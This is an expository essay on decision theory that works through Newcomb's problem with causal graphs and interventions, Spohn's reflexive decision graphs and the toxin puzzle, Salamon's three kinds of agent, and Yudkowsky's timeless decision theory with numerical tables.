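Suppose that the dispositions to one-box and to two-box are equally likely, that the forecast always matches the disposition, and that the act matches it 99% of the time. The probabilities before the agent acts are:

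| Disposition and forecast | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing (box full) | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Two-boxing (box empty) | 0.5% | 49.5% |

The agent takes only the opaque box in 50% of all cases, and takes it and finds it full in 49.5%. Conditioning on the act alone therefore gives a 99% probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, and 1% if the agent two-boxes. The expected value is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

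In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition settles what is in the opaque box, so it screens off the act from the forecast. Once the disposition is known, the act gives no further evidence about what was forecast. Conditioning on both the act and the disposition therefore leaves a single possible payoff, and for either disposition that payoff is $1,000 higher if the agent takes both boxes.

To intervene, delete the factor that links the act to the disposition. The disposition keeps its original probabilities, so the box is full with probability 50% whichever act one sets:

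| Calculation | Box full, if one box / both | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Condition on the act and a one-boxing disposition | 100% / 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Condition on the act and a two-boxing disposition | 0% / 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Intervene on the act | 50% / 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The last row is the average of the two above it, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigned to the dispositions before considering her act. Lewis's formula gives the same row when q, the credence that the box is full, is one half.

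### Three arguments about the past

Three arguments lie behind claims that the agent's choice is "screened off" from the past, and they prove different things.

One version of the argument appeals to the whole present state of the world. The online essay *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* illustrates it with a laptop onto which the writer remembers copying a presentation, though his partner doesn't. Once they have both looked and seen the file, how it got there makes no difference to the coming meeting. In general, the future is independent of the past given the present, because a system's state is by definition everything about its past that bears on its future. Let S be the complete state just before the agent acts and H some past event. Then P(H | A & S) = P(H | S) for any act A.

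The agent doesn't know S, though. The essay makes the same point about limited agents, for whom most of the state lies hidden "behind walls and hills and inside skulls". She has to average over the states she considers possible:

P(H | A) = Σ P(H | S) × P(S | A).

If the agent does not know which state S she is in, her act is evidence about it, so P(S | A) differs from one act to another and her act is again correlated with the past. If she did know S, she would already know whether the million was in the box, and she would no longer be facing Newcomb's problem. The essay adds that when an agent has a memory, the world outside her does not screen off the past from the future unless her memory is included. Some of what she would need to know is therefore about herself.

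A less demanding argument conditions only on the direct causes of the act. The Markov condition implies that, given those causes, the act is independent of everything that is not its effect, including the forecast. In the Newcomb graph the only direct cause is the disposition, and the two middle rows of the table show the result. This is the tickle defence in graph form. But the averaging problem remains. An agent who is unsure of her disposition must weight the two middle rows by the evidence her act gives about it, 99 to 1 in one direction or the other, which again yields expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The argument therefore establishes the fixed-past premise for Ann, who knows the relevant cause of her act, but not for Beth.

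The argument also requires that the causes of the act not fully determine it. If the disposition fully determined the act, nobody with a two-boxing disposition would take one box. The probability of a full box given that combination would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The argument from intervention requires neither self-knowledge nor slack. It gives the forecast the same probability under both acts even if the agent has no idea what she is disposed to do. It is the only one of the three arguments that yields the fixed-past premise in full, but it does so by stipulation, since deleting the factor that links act to disposition amounts to deciding that the act gives no information about the disposition. The proof shows that someone who evaluates her options this way must hold fixed everything her act does not cause, but not that she should evaluate them this way.

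The first two arguments concern what she could infer from learning the act, and their conclusions hold for any agent, causal or evidential, who has the right information. One can't use them to support the third argument by saying that the past is "screened off anyway", because it isn't screened off for an agent who lacks that information.

### Is a choice an intervention?

If choosing were an intervention in the technical sense, this gap would close. Psychologists have found the idea attractive. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* proposes that people deliberate by imagining interventions on simplified causal models, and points out that an event set by an intervention is not evidence about its normal causes. People may well often think this way, but whether the person facing the predictor is right to do so remains open.

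Stern acknowledges that representing yourself as intervening in Newcomb's problem means representing the predictor as unable to predict your choice, when you have every reason to believe that it can. He describes a reply on behalf of the interventionist. Perhaps a choice is genuine only when it is independent of the other factors in the graph, and norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you may be nearly certain that you are not making a genuine choice, but you should still decide on the assumption that you are.

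This reply protects two-boxing but has a serious drawback, because the agent bases her decision on a possibility she thinks very unlikely and ignores the one she believes is actual. A one-boxer could reasonably answer that the predictable choice is the only one the agent has ever had.

Schwarz objects that the required interventions may not exist. A causal model can gather the influences it doesn't list into an error term. Suppose that the agent's disposition completely determines her act, and that the predictor is fallible because it sees the disposition imperfectly. In the worked example, this means moving the 1% of mismatches from the act to the forecast. The evidential figures stay the same, but nothing outside the graph now influences the act, so no event in the story could count as an intervention on it, even though the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz adds that many people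 study decision theory because they want to program artificial agents, and almost nobody thinks a robot's choices are independent of their causes.

Even where interventions exist, they may be the wrong thing to evaluate. Suppose the 1% of mismatched acts come from random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These fluctuations are technically ideal interventions because they move her hand independently of her disposition. But she has no control over them, so it would be strange for her to choose between one box and two by comparing the results of the movements they cause.

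Both objections apply to Glymour and Meek's version, in which an intervention is an event. They don't apply to Pearl's operator, because one can suppose that an act is cut off from its causes even if nothing could cut it off. However, an interventionist who relies on supposition instead gives up the reconciliation that Glymour and Meek hoped for. The two camps then disagree in principle about which kind of supposition should guide a choice, rather than about which events occur when someone decides.

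### When the agent is unsure of the probabilities

Another problem arises even if the agent is certain that she is intervening. The Markov condition is plausible for objective chances, but Stern argues that it can fail for a rational person's degrees of belief. Suppose that rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai are causally unconnected. Two meteorologists have given forecasts for the same day, and you are equally confident in each. The pessimist puts the chance of each event at 80%, and the optimist puts each at 40%. Both treat the events as independent. You therefore begin with 60% confidence in bad air. Then you see rain in New Orleans. The pessimist is now twice as likely as the optimist to be right, so your confidence in bad air in Shanghai should rise to about 67%.

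Schwarz uses this point against the interventionist. Let O be a good outcome that the act does not cause. The agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, the chance that she intervenes to perform the act and the chance of O are both 90%; on the second, both are 10%. The two events are independent under each hypothesis. But her intervening to perform the act is strong evidence for the first hypothesis, and once she conditions on it, her credence in O is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If she intervenes the other way, it is 18%. Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she should therefore perform the act for the sake of an outcome she cannot influence, which is the mistake causal decision theory was meant to prevent.

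Stern had earlier proposed a repair, which Schwarz writes as

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | do(A) & K) × V(O).

Here each K is a causal model with its probabilities, Cr is the agent's credence, V is the value of an outcome, and the sums run over models and outcomes. Her act may be evidence about which model is correct, but the formula weights the models by Cr(K), so that evidence does not affect the calculation. In the example, O gets a probability of 50% either way.

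The repair works, but Schwarz shows that it makes the intervention redundant. The box is already full or empty when the agent chooses, so she can use two models with the same arrows, one in which the forecast was certainly one-boxing and one in which it was certainly two-boxing. If she gives them equal credence, ordinary conditioning on the act within each model yields $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, without deleting the arrow. The resulting theory is more or less the one Lewis and Skyrms had in the early 1980s, with causal models in place of dependency hypotheses. The fixed-past premise no longer follows from the graph, but from using Cr(K) where an evidential decision theorist would use Cr(K | A), which was the original point of disagreement.

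Stern later proposes restricting the chances instead. On a view he calls commonsensical, if naive, a choice is fully yours only if the chances favour none of your options immediately before you make it. Both hypotheses in Schwarz's example would then have to assign intervening a chance of 50%, so intervening would be no evidence for either, and the credence in O would stay at 50%. Stern argues that such a constraint would rescue Glymour and Meek's idea, though he does not commit himself to the constraint. He acknowledges that upbringing, genes and personality seem to bias our choices. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is presumably exploiting some such bias, so anyone who adopts the constraint must deny that most of Newcomb's subjects are really choosing.

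The proof also assumes that the agent has no information about the effects of her act. In Stern's example, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking and a genetic condition can each cause low weight, and the condition is much more dangerous. In an extreme version, a baby is underweight exactly when its mother smokes or it has the condition, and the condition affects 10% of babies. Given the oracle's news, the probability of the condition is 10% if she smokes and 100% if she does not. The baby's genes are already fixed, but even if she intervenes freely, her intervention is evidence about them. The example has the same structure as the wet pavement, with smoking in place of the sprinkler and the gene in place of the rain.

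Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends the interventionist approach to such foreknowledge, including cases with crystal balls and time travellers. Stern devised a separate procedure for updating on evidence about outcomes, but concedes that it is principled only if one gives up the usual interventionist account of choice in such cases.

### The four buttons

The operator do(A) does not change the probabilities of past events, so an agent must determine them before applying it. *Causal decision theories* describes a case in which a causal decision theorist loses money by starting with the wrong probabilities.

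Two-thirds of the population take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent must press one of four buttons, which determine how many boxes she takes and whether she pays a $900 fee. Her winnings are taxed at 50% unless she pays the fee. The table shows her after-tax income, and the last column shows its expected value if she is two-thirds confident that the predictor forecast one-boxing.

| Button | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Expected value |
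|---|---|---|---|
| W: both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 | $333,833 |
| X: one box, no fee | $500,000 | $0 | $333,333 |
| Y: both boxes, with fee | $1,000,100 | $100 | $666,767 |
| Z: one box, with fee | $999,100 | −$900 | $665,767 |

She presses Y and receives $100. Y is a way of taking both boxes, so an excellent predictor will have foreseen her choice and left the opaque box empty. She would have received $500 if she had pressed W, which also takes both boxes. She gave up $900 to protect a million dollars, though her own decision gave her strong reason to think the million was not there.

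The $400 loss is awkward for causal decision theorists because the objection doesn't depend on any sympathy for one-boxing. But Y beats W whenever the probability of a full box is above 0.08%, so the objection works only if the predictor is wrong about two-boxers less than once in 1,250 times. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, an agent who knows that she will take both boxes should still pay the fee, since Y is then worth $10,100 and W $5,500.

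The proposed repair lets the agent treat her first impulse as evidence and recalculate until nothing changes, much as in Eells's metatickle defence. From her impulse to press Y, she infers that she is about to take both boxes, so she becomes almost certain that the opaque box is empty. W now looks better than Y by nearly $400. Since pressing W also means taking both boxes, leaning towards it doesn't change her beliefs, and she presses W. She obeys the fixed-past premise throughout, because at each stage she uses the same probability for all four buttons, even though its value changes between stages. The repair saves her $400 but does not move her towards Z, where an evidential decision theorist who trusts the predictor would collect $999,100.

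For some problems, the recalculation never ends. In Death in Damascus, Death, who predicts people as well as Newcomb's predictor does, has told a man that he will die tomorrow in whichever city he chooses. When the man notices himself leaning towards staying in Damascus, he concludes that Aleppo is safe, but once he leans towards Aleppo, he concludes that Damascus is safe. Causal decision theorists can stop the cycle by letting him pick a city at random, with equal chances of each.

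Yudkowsky objected that randomising still leaves the man open to predictable losses. As *Causal decision theories* reports the argument, the man treats his random choice as independent of Death's prediction, so he expects a 50% chance of survival. Offered a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he lives, he will buy it and immediately want to sell it back. Once on the road to Aleppo, he will also realise that Aleppo is fatal and try to turn round. The article concludes that one might still regard the stability of causal decision theory as an unsolved problem.

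### What the argument assumes

The Markov condition is reasonable only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables. If the Newcomb graph omits the disposition, the forecast and the act are unconnected, and their 99% correlation is unexplained. The argument from direct causes fails without this assumption of completeness, because the act and the forecast may share a cause that the graph does not list. Glymour and Meek's version similarly requires that the intervention itself share no cause with the forecast. If the predictor can foresee the agent's interventions, some earlier condition causes both the intervention and the forecast, and the intervention is as informative about the box as an ordinary act.

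The error terms must also be independent of one another. Suppose the predictor foresees even the 1% of acts that go against the agent's disposition, so that the forecast always matches the act. Someone who knows she has a one-boxing disposition should now expect $1,000,000 from one box and only $1,000 from both, because the disposition no longer screens off the forecast from the act. Stern shows that self-knowledge can fail in this way, using a similar predictor that considers both what the agent is inclined to do and whether she will follow through.

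Pearl's operator is much less sensitive to either assumption. If we add the omitted common cause or link the error terms, do(A) cuts one more connection to the act. The forecast keeps its probability of 50%, and two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead. As long as no arrow runs from the act to the forecast, the predictor's accuracy does not affect the calculation. This is why the argument from intervention looks so secure, and why evidence about the predictor can never count against it.

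The screening-off argument requires the assumption that the agent chooses her physical act. *Causal decision theories* includes this assumption in its definition of the theory, which considers the consequences of "your physical act" while holding everything up to that moment fixed. *Intervention* makes the assumption visible by considering where in the graph the choice is located. Causal decision theorists place the choice at the end of the graph, at the behaviour, and treat character as already given.

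Nothing in Pearl's mathematics requires this. Keep the same graph and the same numbers, but intervene on the disposition instead of the act. The forecast is an effect of the disposition, so its probability changes:

do(disposition = one-boxing): 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $1,000,010

do(disposition = two-boxing): 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990

The theorem holds here too. Setting the disposition can change the probabilities only of its effects, and no arrow runs backwards in time. Yet an agent who sets her disposition prefers the disposition to one-box by almost a million dollars. Later theorists added a node for the output of a computation and intervened there. It is far from obvious that an agent can still set her disposition when she is standing in front of the boxes and the predictor has left.

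## Which event is the choice? Spohn and Salamon, 2003–2012

Under Pearl's rules, an agent who could set her disposition would prefer to be a one-boxer. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) argued that she can do something very like this, because her choice is the state of mind that leads to her act rather than the act itself. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, with an account he considered very close to Glymour and Meek's. He still regarded himself as a causal decision theorist, and he restated the argument in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012).

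One-boxers end up richer, and Spohn had grown dissatisfied with the usual reply that nobody can help it if a predictor rewards irrationality. He imagined facing Newcomb's problem once a day for a hundred days. A causal decision theorist knows that she will take both boxes on the last day, and that the predictor will expect it. She therefore has no reason to act differently the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. She ends up with $100,000, while a consistent one-boxer ends up with about $100 million. Spohn found this absurd and concluded that something was wrong with the analysis of the single-day problem.

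### The toxin puzzle

His clearest example is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner shows at midnight tonight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. The payment depends only on the scan, so you don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. But by noon you will have no reason to drink it, and you already know this, so it seems that you can't sincerely intend to.

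Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the sickness. If you decide at noon tomorrow, drinking leaves you $500 worse off whatever the scanner found. If you decide tonight, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to drink is worth nothing. Spohn thinks you can decide tonight and should then carry out the decision. Being decided, in his sense, includes intending not to reopen the question, so someone who expects to reconsider at noon has not decided yet, and the scanner would correctly report that.

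On this account, a decision can come well before the act and can have effects that do not pass through the act. Both ideas are fairly ordinary. People get up and do what they settled on the night before, and their intentions show in their faces and gestures as well as in what they do. Spohn says his whole argument depends on such side effects being possible.

### Adding the decision to the graph

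Spohn calls a graph reflexive if it includes the agent's own decision state, the beliefs and desires that together amount to an intention to act. An ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem leaves this state out. It has an arrow from the forecast to the payoff and another from the act to the payoff, but none between the forecast and the act, so two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing.

Eells's account of the problem corresponds to a reflexive graph in which an unknown earlier condition causes both the forecast and the decision state, and the decision state causes the act. Setting the decision state does not affect the earlier condition, so the probability of the forecast does not change and two-boxing is again the better choice.

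Spohn's own graph has no unknown condition. The decision state has one arrow to the forecast and one to the act, and each of those has an arrow to the payoff. If the act always follows the decision and the predictor is right 95% of the time, then

deciding on one box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 = $950,000

deciding on both boxes: 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,001,000 = $51,000

Every causal arrow points forward in time, and the forecast is an ordinary effect of the variable the agent sets. Eells's appeal to self-knowledge does not restore the case for two-boxing, because the agent is choosing the state she knows about.

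Spohn's view differs from evidential decision theory, as his treatment of the smoking gene shows. In the usual story he recommends smoking, because neither the desire to smoke nor the act does any harm. He then changes the story so that the desire causes cancer by some route other than smoking. In that case, he thinks a rational person would neither smoke nor want to. For Spohn, a correlation between an act and an earlier event matters only when the decision causes both.

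### The shadow arrow

Spohn also wanted to show how his graph relates to the ordinary kind, which has no decision states. Removing a common cause from a graph leaves its two effects correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them, normally from the earlier effect to the later one. An arrow in such a graph may therefore mean only that the two variables share a cause the graph omits.

Removing the decision state from Spohn's graph in this way would leave an arrow from the forecast to the act. The next step, which comes from Pearl, is to delete every arrow into the act, because the agent sets it. This removes the arrow from the forecast, which makes two-boxing the better choice.

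Spohn avoids this result by changing the rule for removing decision states. The new arrow always runs from the act to the decision's other effects, even if it points back in time. This arrow remains after the deletion, so the final graph has an arrow from the act to the earlier forecast. He calls it a "shadow arrow". It represents the missing common cause, and he denies that it represents backward causation.

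His reason for the change is that the timing of the other effects makes no difference to the causal structure. Suppose that the predictor records the agent's decision state beforehand but works out the forecast only after she has acted. Under the normal rule, the arrow would then run from the act to the forecast, and one-boxing would be the right choice. It would be odd if the right choice depended on when the predictor worked out the forecast.

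That is a good reason to treat the two cases alike, but one could also do so by leaving out the arrow in both. Applying Pearl's rule to the full graph has this effect. If one first intervenes on the act, cutting the arrow from the decision state, and then removes the decision state, nothing connects the act with the forecast. Whether the arrow appears therefore depends on the order of the two steps. The shadow arrow is an accurate summary for someone who already accepts that the agent sets her decision state, but it gives no independent reason to accept this. Spohn relies on the same claim when he sums up his argument by saying that the best decision and the best act can differ, and that when they do, rationality requires the best decision.

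### Salamon's three kinds of agent

In *Decision theory*, a post on the discussion site Less Wrong, Anna Salamon (2009) reached the same question by asking how one might program an agent to use Pearl's graphs. The agent can use the rules to work out what would happen if a variable took a certain value, but the rules don't specify which variable represents its options. Salamon thought there were at least three plausible candidates.

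An agent can intervene on its act in the ordinary graph, which has no arrow from the act to the forecast. Salamon takes this to be causal decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) later formalised the theory in the same way, with a single node for the action.

An agent can instead intervene on its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its behaviour. This variable has an arrow to the act, and another to the forecast because the predictor scans the agent's brain. The agent reasons that one-boxing circuitry would lead the predictor to fill the box.

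Salamon's remaining candidate, which she took from Yudkowsky, is the output of the algorithm that the agent is running. This variable is the answer to a mathematical problem. Arrows run from it to the agent's act and to the forecast of any predictor who works out the same answer, even one who has never interacted with the agent's brain.

The last two agents both take one box, but they can disagree in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that the other player runs the same algorithm and cannot scan the agent:

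| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem with a brain scan | Prisoner's Dilemma without a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | Takes both boxes | Does not cooperate |
| Its physical inner workings | Takes one box | Does not cooperate |
| The output of its algorithm | Takes one box | Cooperates |

An agent that sets its inner workings cooperates only if having cooperative workings would physically cause the other player to cooperate. Without a scan, no causal path leads from one player's circuits to the other's.

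Spohn's decision state resembles Salamon's inner workings, since it affects the forecast through ordinary physical causes. But the main purpose of Spohn's 2003 paper was to justify cooperation between prisoners who cannot communicate. In standard game theory, each player takes the probabilities of the other's acts as given. Spohn defined a *dependency equilibrium*, a joint probability distribution over the players' acts in which those acts may be correlated. Every act that a player has some chance of performing must maximize her expected utility, calculated from the probabilities of the other player's acts conditional on her own.

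In Lewis's version of the dilemma, both players declining the thousand is a dependency equilibrium if, in the unlikely event that one took it, the other would almost certainly have taken it too. Declining is then worth $1,000,000, and taking the thousand is worth about $1,000.

To explain such a correlation, Spohn draws a double arrow between the two players' decision states. He suggests that the states last long enough to influence each other, and that rational players should see themselves as entangled even if they have not communicated. This is much less convincing than his treatment of the toxin, because the scanner reads the drinker's brain, while nothing in the story carries influence between two prison cells. Spohn imagines a critic objecting that a prisoner could break the entanglement and harm only his partner, and he calls this the hardest question of all. He replies only that the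 players *may* represent their decisions as linked. Salamon's algorithm outputs would at least explain the correlation without a signal between the cells.

### A resolution made in advance

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the agent should commit to taking one box in one version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, she hears about the boxes the day before the predictor examines her, and can bind herself irrevocably to taking one box or both. Her resolution causes the state that the predictor will examine, and that state causes both the forecast and her act. With a 99% accurate predictor, binding herself to one box is worth $990,000, and binding herself to both is worth $11,000. Because the forecast is still in the future and depends causally on her resolution, a causal decision theorist chooses to be bound to one box. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the restraint if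 she expects that she would otherwise take both boxes, but she has no reason to buy it if she expects to take one box anyway.

Now suppose she makes the resolution but nothing enforces it. The causal decision theorist will reconsider when she reaches the boxes, see that the forecast has already been made, and take both. She can foresee this the day before, and so can the predictor. Spohn thinks a rational person would keep the resolution. When his critic points out that the drinker in the toxin puzzle can decide again and would be better off, he answers, "Yes, I can, but I shouldn't". He thinks people may need protection from weakness, but not from their own rationality. Ulysses was wise to have himself tied to the mast, because no ordinary resolve could have withstood the Sirens. Drinking the toxin takes some courage, while keeping the resolution in Newcomb's problem takes very little, since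 the agent has no disgust to overcome.

In the usual version of the problem, the agent has made no resolution, because she first learns about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn and the causal decision theorist can still accept that some earlier state of hers caused the forecast and will influence her act. They can also agree on every probability, and on the theorem that setting a variable leaves its non-effects unchanged. They disagree about which variable she is now setting. The causal decision theorist says that it is the act and that she must hold the earlier state fixed, while Spohn counts the earlier state as the decision and the forecast as one of its effects.

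The fixed-past premise covers only what happened before the choice, so it doesn't settle which event is the choice. If the choice is the earlier state, the forecast came after it, and Spohn can accept the premise without taking both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) allowed a similar position in a formal framework by giving the agent's decision rule its own variable and letting the forecast depend on the rule rather than the act.

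### Can she choose a state that is already past?

The causal decision theorist can reply that Spohn's argument requires the decision to be a state the agent can no longer set. The predictor examined an earlier state, from before she had heard of the boxes. She is deliberating now, and her deliberation will end in a different, present state. In a graph that includes both, the earlier state has arrows to the forecast and to the present state, and the present state has an arrow to the act. Setting the present state does not change the forecast, so two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing.

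The objection doesn't require that choices have no causes. Causal decision theorists often treat a choice as an intervention and infer that it shares no cause with any earlier event. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* calls this inference faulty, because decision theory itself must regard an act as caused by the agent's mental set-up. That criticism of the inference is fair, but it doesn't affect the question of dates.

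In 2003, Spohn answered that the timing of the decision is also up to the agent. Standing before the boxes, she may regard herself as having decided long ago, in principle as early as when she first became rational, and she should do so because an early decision has the higher expected utility. Taken literally, this can't be right, because whether she decided last year is now a question of historical fact, and the fact that she would profit from having done so is no reason to believe that she did.

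Spohn's better answer is that deliberation can reveal a commitment that was already there. He remarks that you have probably never asked yourself whether polar bears live in Africa, but your mind was made up long ago. In the same way, a rational person may have been committed to one-boxing all along without thinking about it. The predictor has seen that she is consistently rational and inferred what she would do, so it need not have watched her consider the boxes. Spohn admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part and that the weakness does not arise in the toxin puzzle.

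The comparison with beliefs is good but limited, because discovering a commitment is different from choosing it. If the agent finds that she was committed to one box, she has learned that the million is probably there, and the causal decision theorist will tell her to take the thousand as well. If she finds that she was committed to both, Spohn can say that she ought to have been committed to one box, but that doesn't help her now.

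Spohn's own history illustrates the difficulty. A predictor that examined him in 1985 would have found a convinced two-boxer. If it had left the opaque box empty and presented the boxes to him in 2003, his change of mind would have cost him $1,000. He could fairly object that a reliable predictor would have foreseen the change. But it would have had to predict this from the causes of his later decision, because he had not yet made that decision in 1985. Eells's graph represents this case, and Spohn agrees that in it one should take both boxes.

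His theory therefore recommends one-boxing only if the predictor responded to the decision itself, or to the settled rationality that he identifies with it. He accepts this in the 2003 paper. Since the story doesn't explain how the predictor works, he claims only that an agent may see her situation his way, not that she must. By 2012 he was making a stronger claim in the subtitle of his paper, that causal decision theorists "should one-box".

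Salamon's second agent has a similar problem, which came up in the comments on her post. A reader described a predictor who looks only at the colour of a dot on the agent's forehead, because in the past blue dots have gone with two-boxing and red dots with one-boxing. The reader thought all three agents should take both boxes. Someone replied that an agent who sets its inner workings might still take one. It could imagine that its workings had been different before the predictor learned what the colours meant, in which case the predictor would have learned a different rule.

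So an agent of this kind needs a date at which to make the imagined change. If the date is later than the scan, the agent takes both boxes like any causal decision theorist, and if it is early enough, even the predictor's methods may count as effects of the agent's choice. Pearl's rules do not specify the date. An agent who sets the output of an algorithm doesn't need one, because the output has no date, but she has to explain how a physical act of deliberation can determine the answer to a mathematical problem.

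## Timeless decision theory and the outputs of computations, 2010

An agent who sets the output of her algorithm doesn't have to say when the change happens, but she needs a reason to think that the same output can appear both in her act and in an earlier prediction of it. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* offers one, starting from a general point about belief. You can know every physical fact about two distant machines, and know that neither affects the other, and still be right to expect their outputs to match.

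### Dice in sealed envelopes

For contrast, Yudkowsky first describes a correlation that inspection removes. Someone rolls a six-sided die, writes the result on two slips of paper and sends them in sealed envelopes to two confederates, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each confederate rolls her own die and adds the result to the number in her envelope. The two rolls are so close together in time that not even light could travel between them.

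An observer who has seen none of the dice expects a total of 7 on Neptune, on average. If she hears that the Mongolian total is 10, she can infer that the envelopes contain a 4, a 5 or a 6, with equal probability. She now expects an average of 8.5 on Neptune and rules out a total of 4, which previously had a one in twelve chance.

A graph containing only the confederates' dice and their totals is therefore wrong. It has no path between the totals, so the Markov condition implies that they are independent. Adding the original roll as a common cause fixes this. Someone who opens an envelope and finds a 4 expects a total of 7.5 on Neptune, whatever total she hears from Mongolia. Once she has observed everything physical that the two totals have in common, learning one doesn't change what she expects of the other.

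### Two calculators

The next example replaces the confederates with two calculators from the same factory. Each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer, again at times that rule out any signal between them. You have examined both, transistor by transistor, and are satisfied that they will multiply correctly. You haven't done the multiplication yourself, but you know the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

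If you have no reason to favour either number, you should give each screen a 50% chance of showing 669186. You should also give a 50% chance to both screens showing it, because you know both calculators will do the same multiplication. If the two results were independent, that probability would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

| Mongolian screen | Neptunian screen | Your credence | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
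| 669186 | 669186 | 50% | 25% |
| 669168 | 669168 | 50% | 25% |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0% | 25% |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0% | 25% |

The screens are correlated, as the totals were, but this time you have no envelope left to open. You could end your uncertainty by noticing that 8 × 7 ends in 6, so the product must end in 6 too. You would learn nothing new about either machine, only a consequence of facts you already had.

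Yudkowsky uses bets to show what it would cost to ignore the correlation. A ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669186 is worth $5 to you, as is one that pays $10 if the Neptunian screen shows 669168, so each is well worth buying for $1. But a ticket that pays $100 only if both things happen isn't worth even 10 cents, because they can't both happen. Someone who took the screens to be independent would value that ticket at $25 and would lose whatever she paid for it. She would also turn down a $2 ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one of the two things happens. That ticket is certain to make 10 cents, but she would put the probability of a payout at 75% and the ticket's value at about $1.58.

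Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. But the number on a slip in a sealed envelope is fixed too, and people still bet on it sensibly. Yudkowsky imagines forcing the objector to choose between being shot if the product is 669186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times running. A sensible person who can't do the arithmetic takes the first gamble. (It would kill her, as it happens, since 669186 is the right answer. The second would have killed her fifteen times in sixteen.)

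### The logical node

The remedy is again to add a common ancestor to the graph, in this case a logical node, which is a variable that stands for the unknown output of a computation, wherever it is carried out. In the calculator graph, the factory has an arrow to each calculator's internal state, and each internal state has an arrow to its own screen. The logical node for 678 × 987 has arrows to both screens.

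A "computation" here is an algorithm with all its inputs filled in. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm whose answer depends on its input. Filling in 678 gives the computation 678 × 987, which has the same answer wherever it is carried out correctly.

Without the logical node, the graph violates the Markov condition. Its only common cause is the factory, and you have already seen what the factory produced. Your remaining uncertainty about one screen should therefore be independent of your uncertainty about the other, but the two are correlated. Yudkowsky had given a shorter version of this argument the year before in a post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, with calculators on Mars and Venus set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on Venus knows what Mars will show. To satisfy the rules for causal graphs, the graph needs another node that explains this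 inference, because the physical nodes can't.

With the node in place, the usual rules work again. Suppose each calculator has an independent 1% chance of a fault that makes it display the wrong one of the two numbers. Before you know the product,

P(both show 669186) = 0.5 × 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.4901,

while each screen on its own still has a probability of 0.5. If you then do the multiplication, the probability that both show 669186 becomes 0.9801. This is 0.99 × 0.99, so the screens are now independent. The answer to the sum screens off one screen from the other, which the complete physical description failed to do.

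Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about a computation is "causelike", meaning that it obeys the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a physical cause. He denies that this view commits him to calculations that exist in a Platonic heaven and act on the screens.

That modesty limits what the calculator example proves. Stern's example of two meteorologists had already shown that the Markov condition can fail for a reasonable person's credences while it holds for the objective chances. The same is true of the calculators. Given their inspected state, and leaving faults aside, each was certain to show 669186, so the chance that both would is 1 × 1 and the screens are independent under the objective chances. A causal decision theorist can say that the physical graph was already complete and that the extra node describes the observer. In Stern's example, though, learning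 one more fact about the world, namely which forecaster was right, would have removed the correlation. With the calculators, the observer has every fact that fixes the chances and still doesn't know what the chances are.

### Newcomb's problem with a copied agent

Yudkowsky builds a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor works like the second calculator. The agent, Andy, is perhaps a human mind transferred to a computer, and he runs on hardware that can be copied exactly. At 7AM the experimenters copy him and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it the same recording that Andy will hear later, and have it choose between the boxes. If the copy takes only one box, they put the million in the opaque box. Otherwise they leave it empty. At 8AM Andy makes his choice.

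The recording says that the box has already been filled or left empty. This is true when the Andy who chooses at 8AM hears it, but not yet when the copy does. The copy has to hear it anyway because the two runs must match.

The graph has an arrow from Andy's state at 7AM to the copy and another to Andy at 8AM. The copy's choice has an arrow to the box. The logical node, which stands for the output of Andy's decision process, has arrows to both choices. Setting this node to "one box" makes the copy take one box, so the box is full, and Andy takes it. Setting it to "both" leaves the box empty. If q is the probability that the box is full before any intervention, the two ways of intervening compare as follows:

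| Node the agent sets | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical act at 8AM | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Output of the computation | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Timeless decision theory is the rule of choosing by the bottom row. In general, the agent picks the output A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation outputs A □→ O),

where the sum runs over outcomes O, U is utility, and □→ stands for "if it were that …, it would be that …". *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) cites the rule in a form that also covers other computations whose results depend on the agent's.

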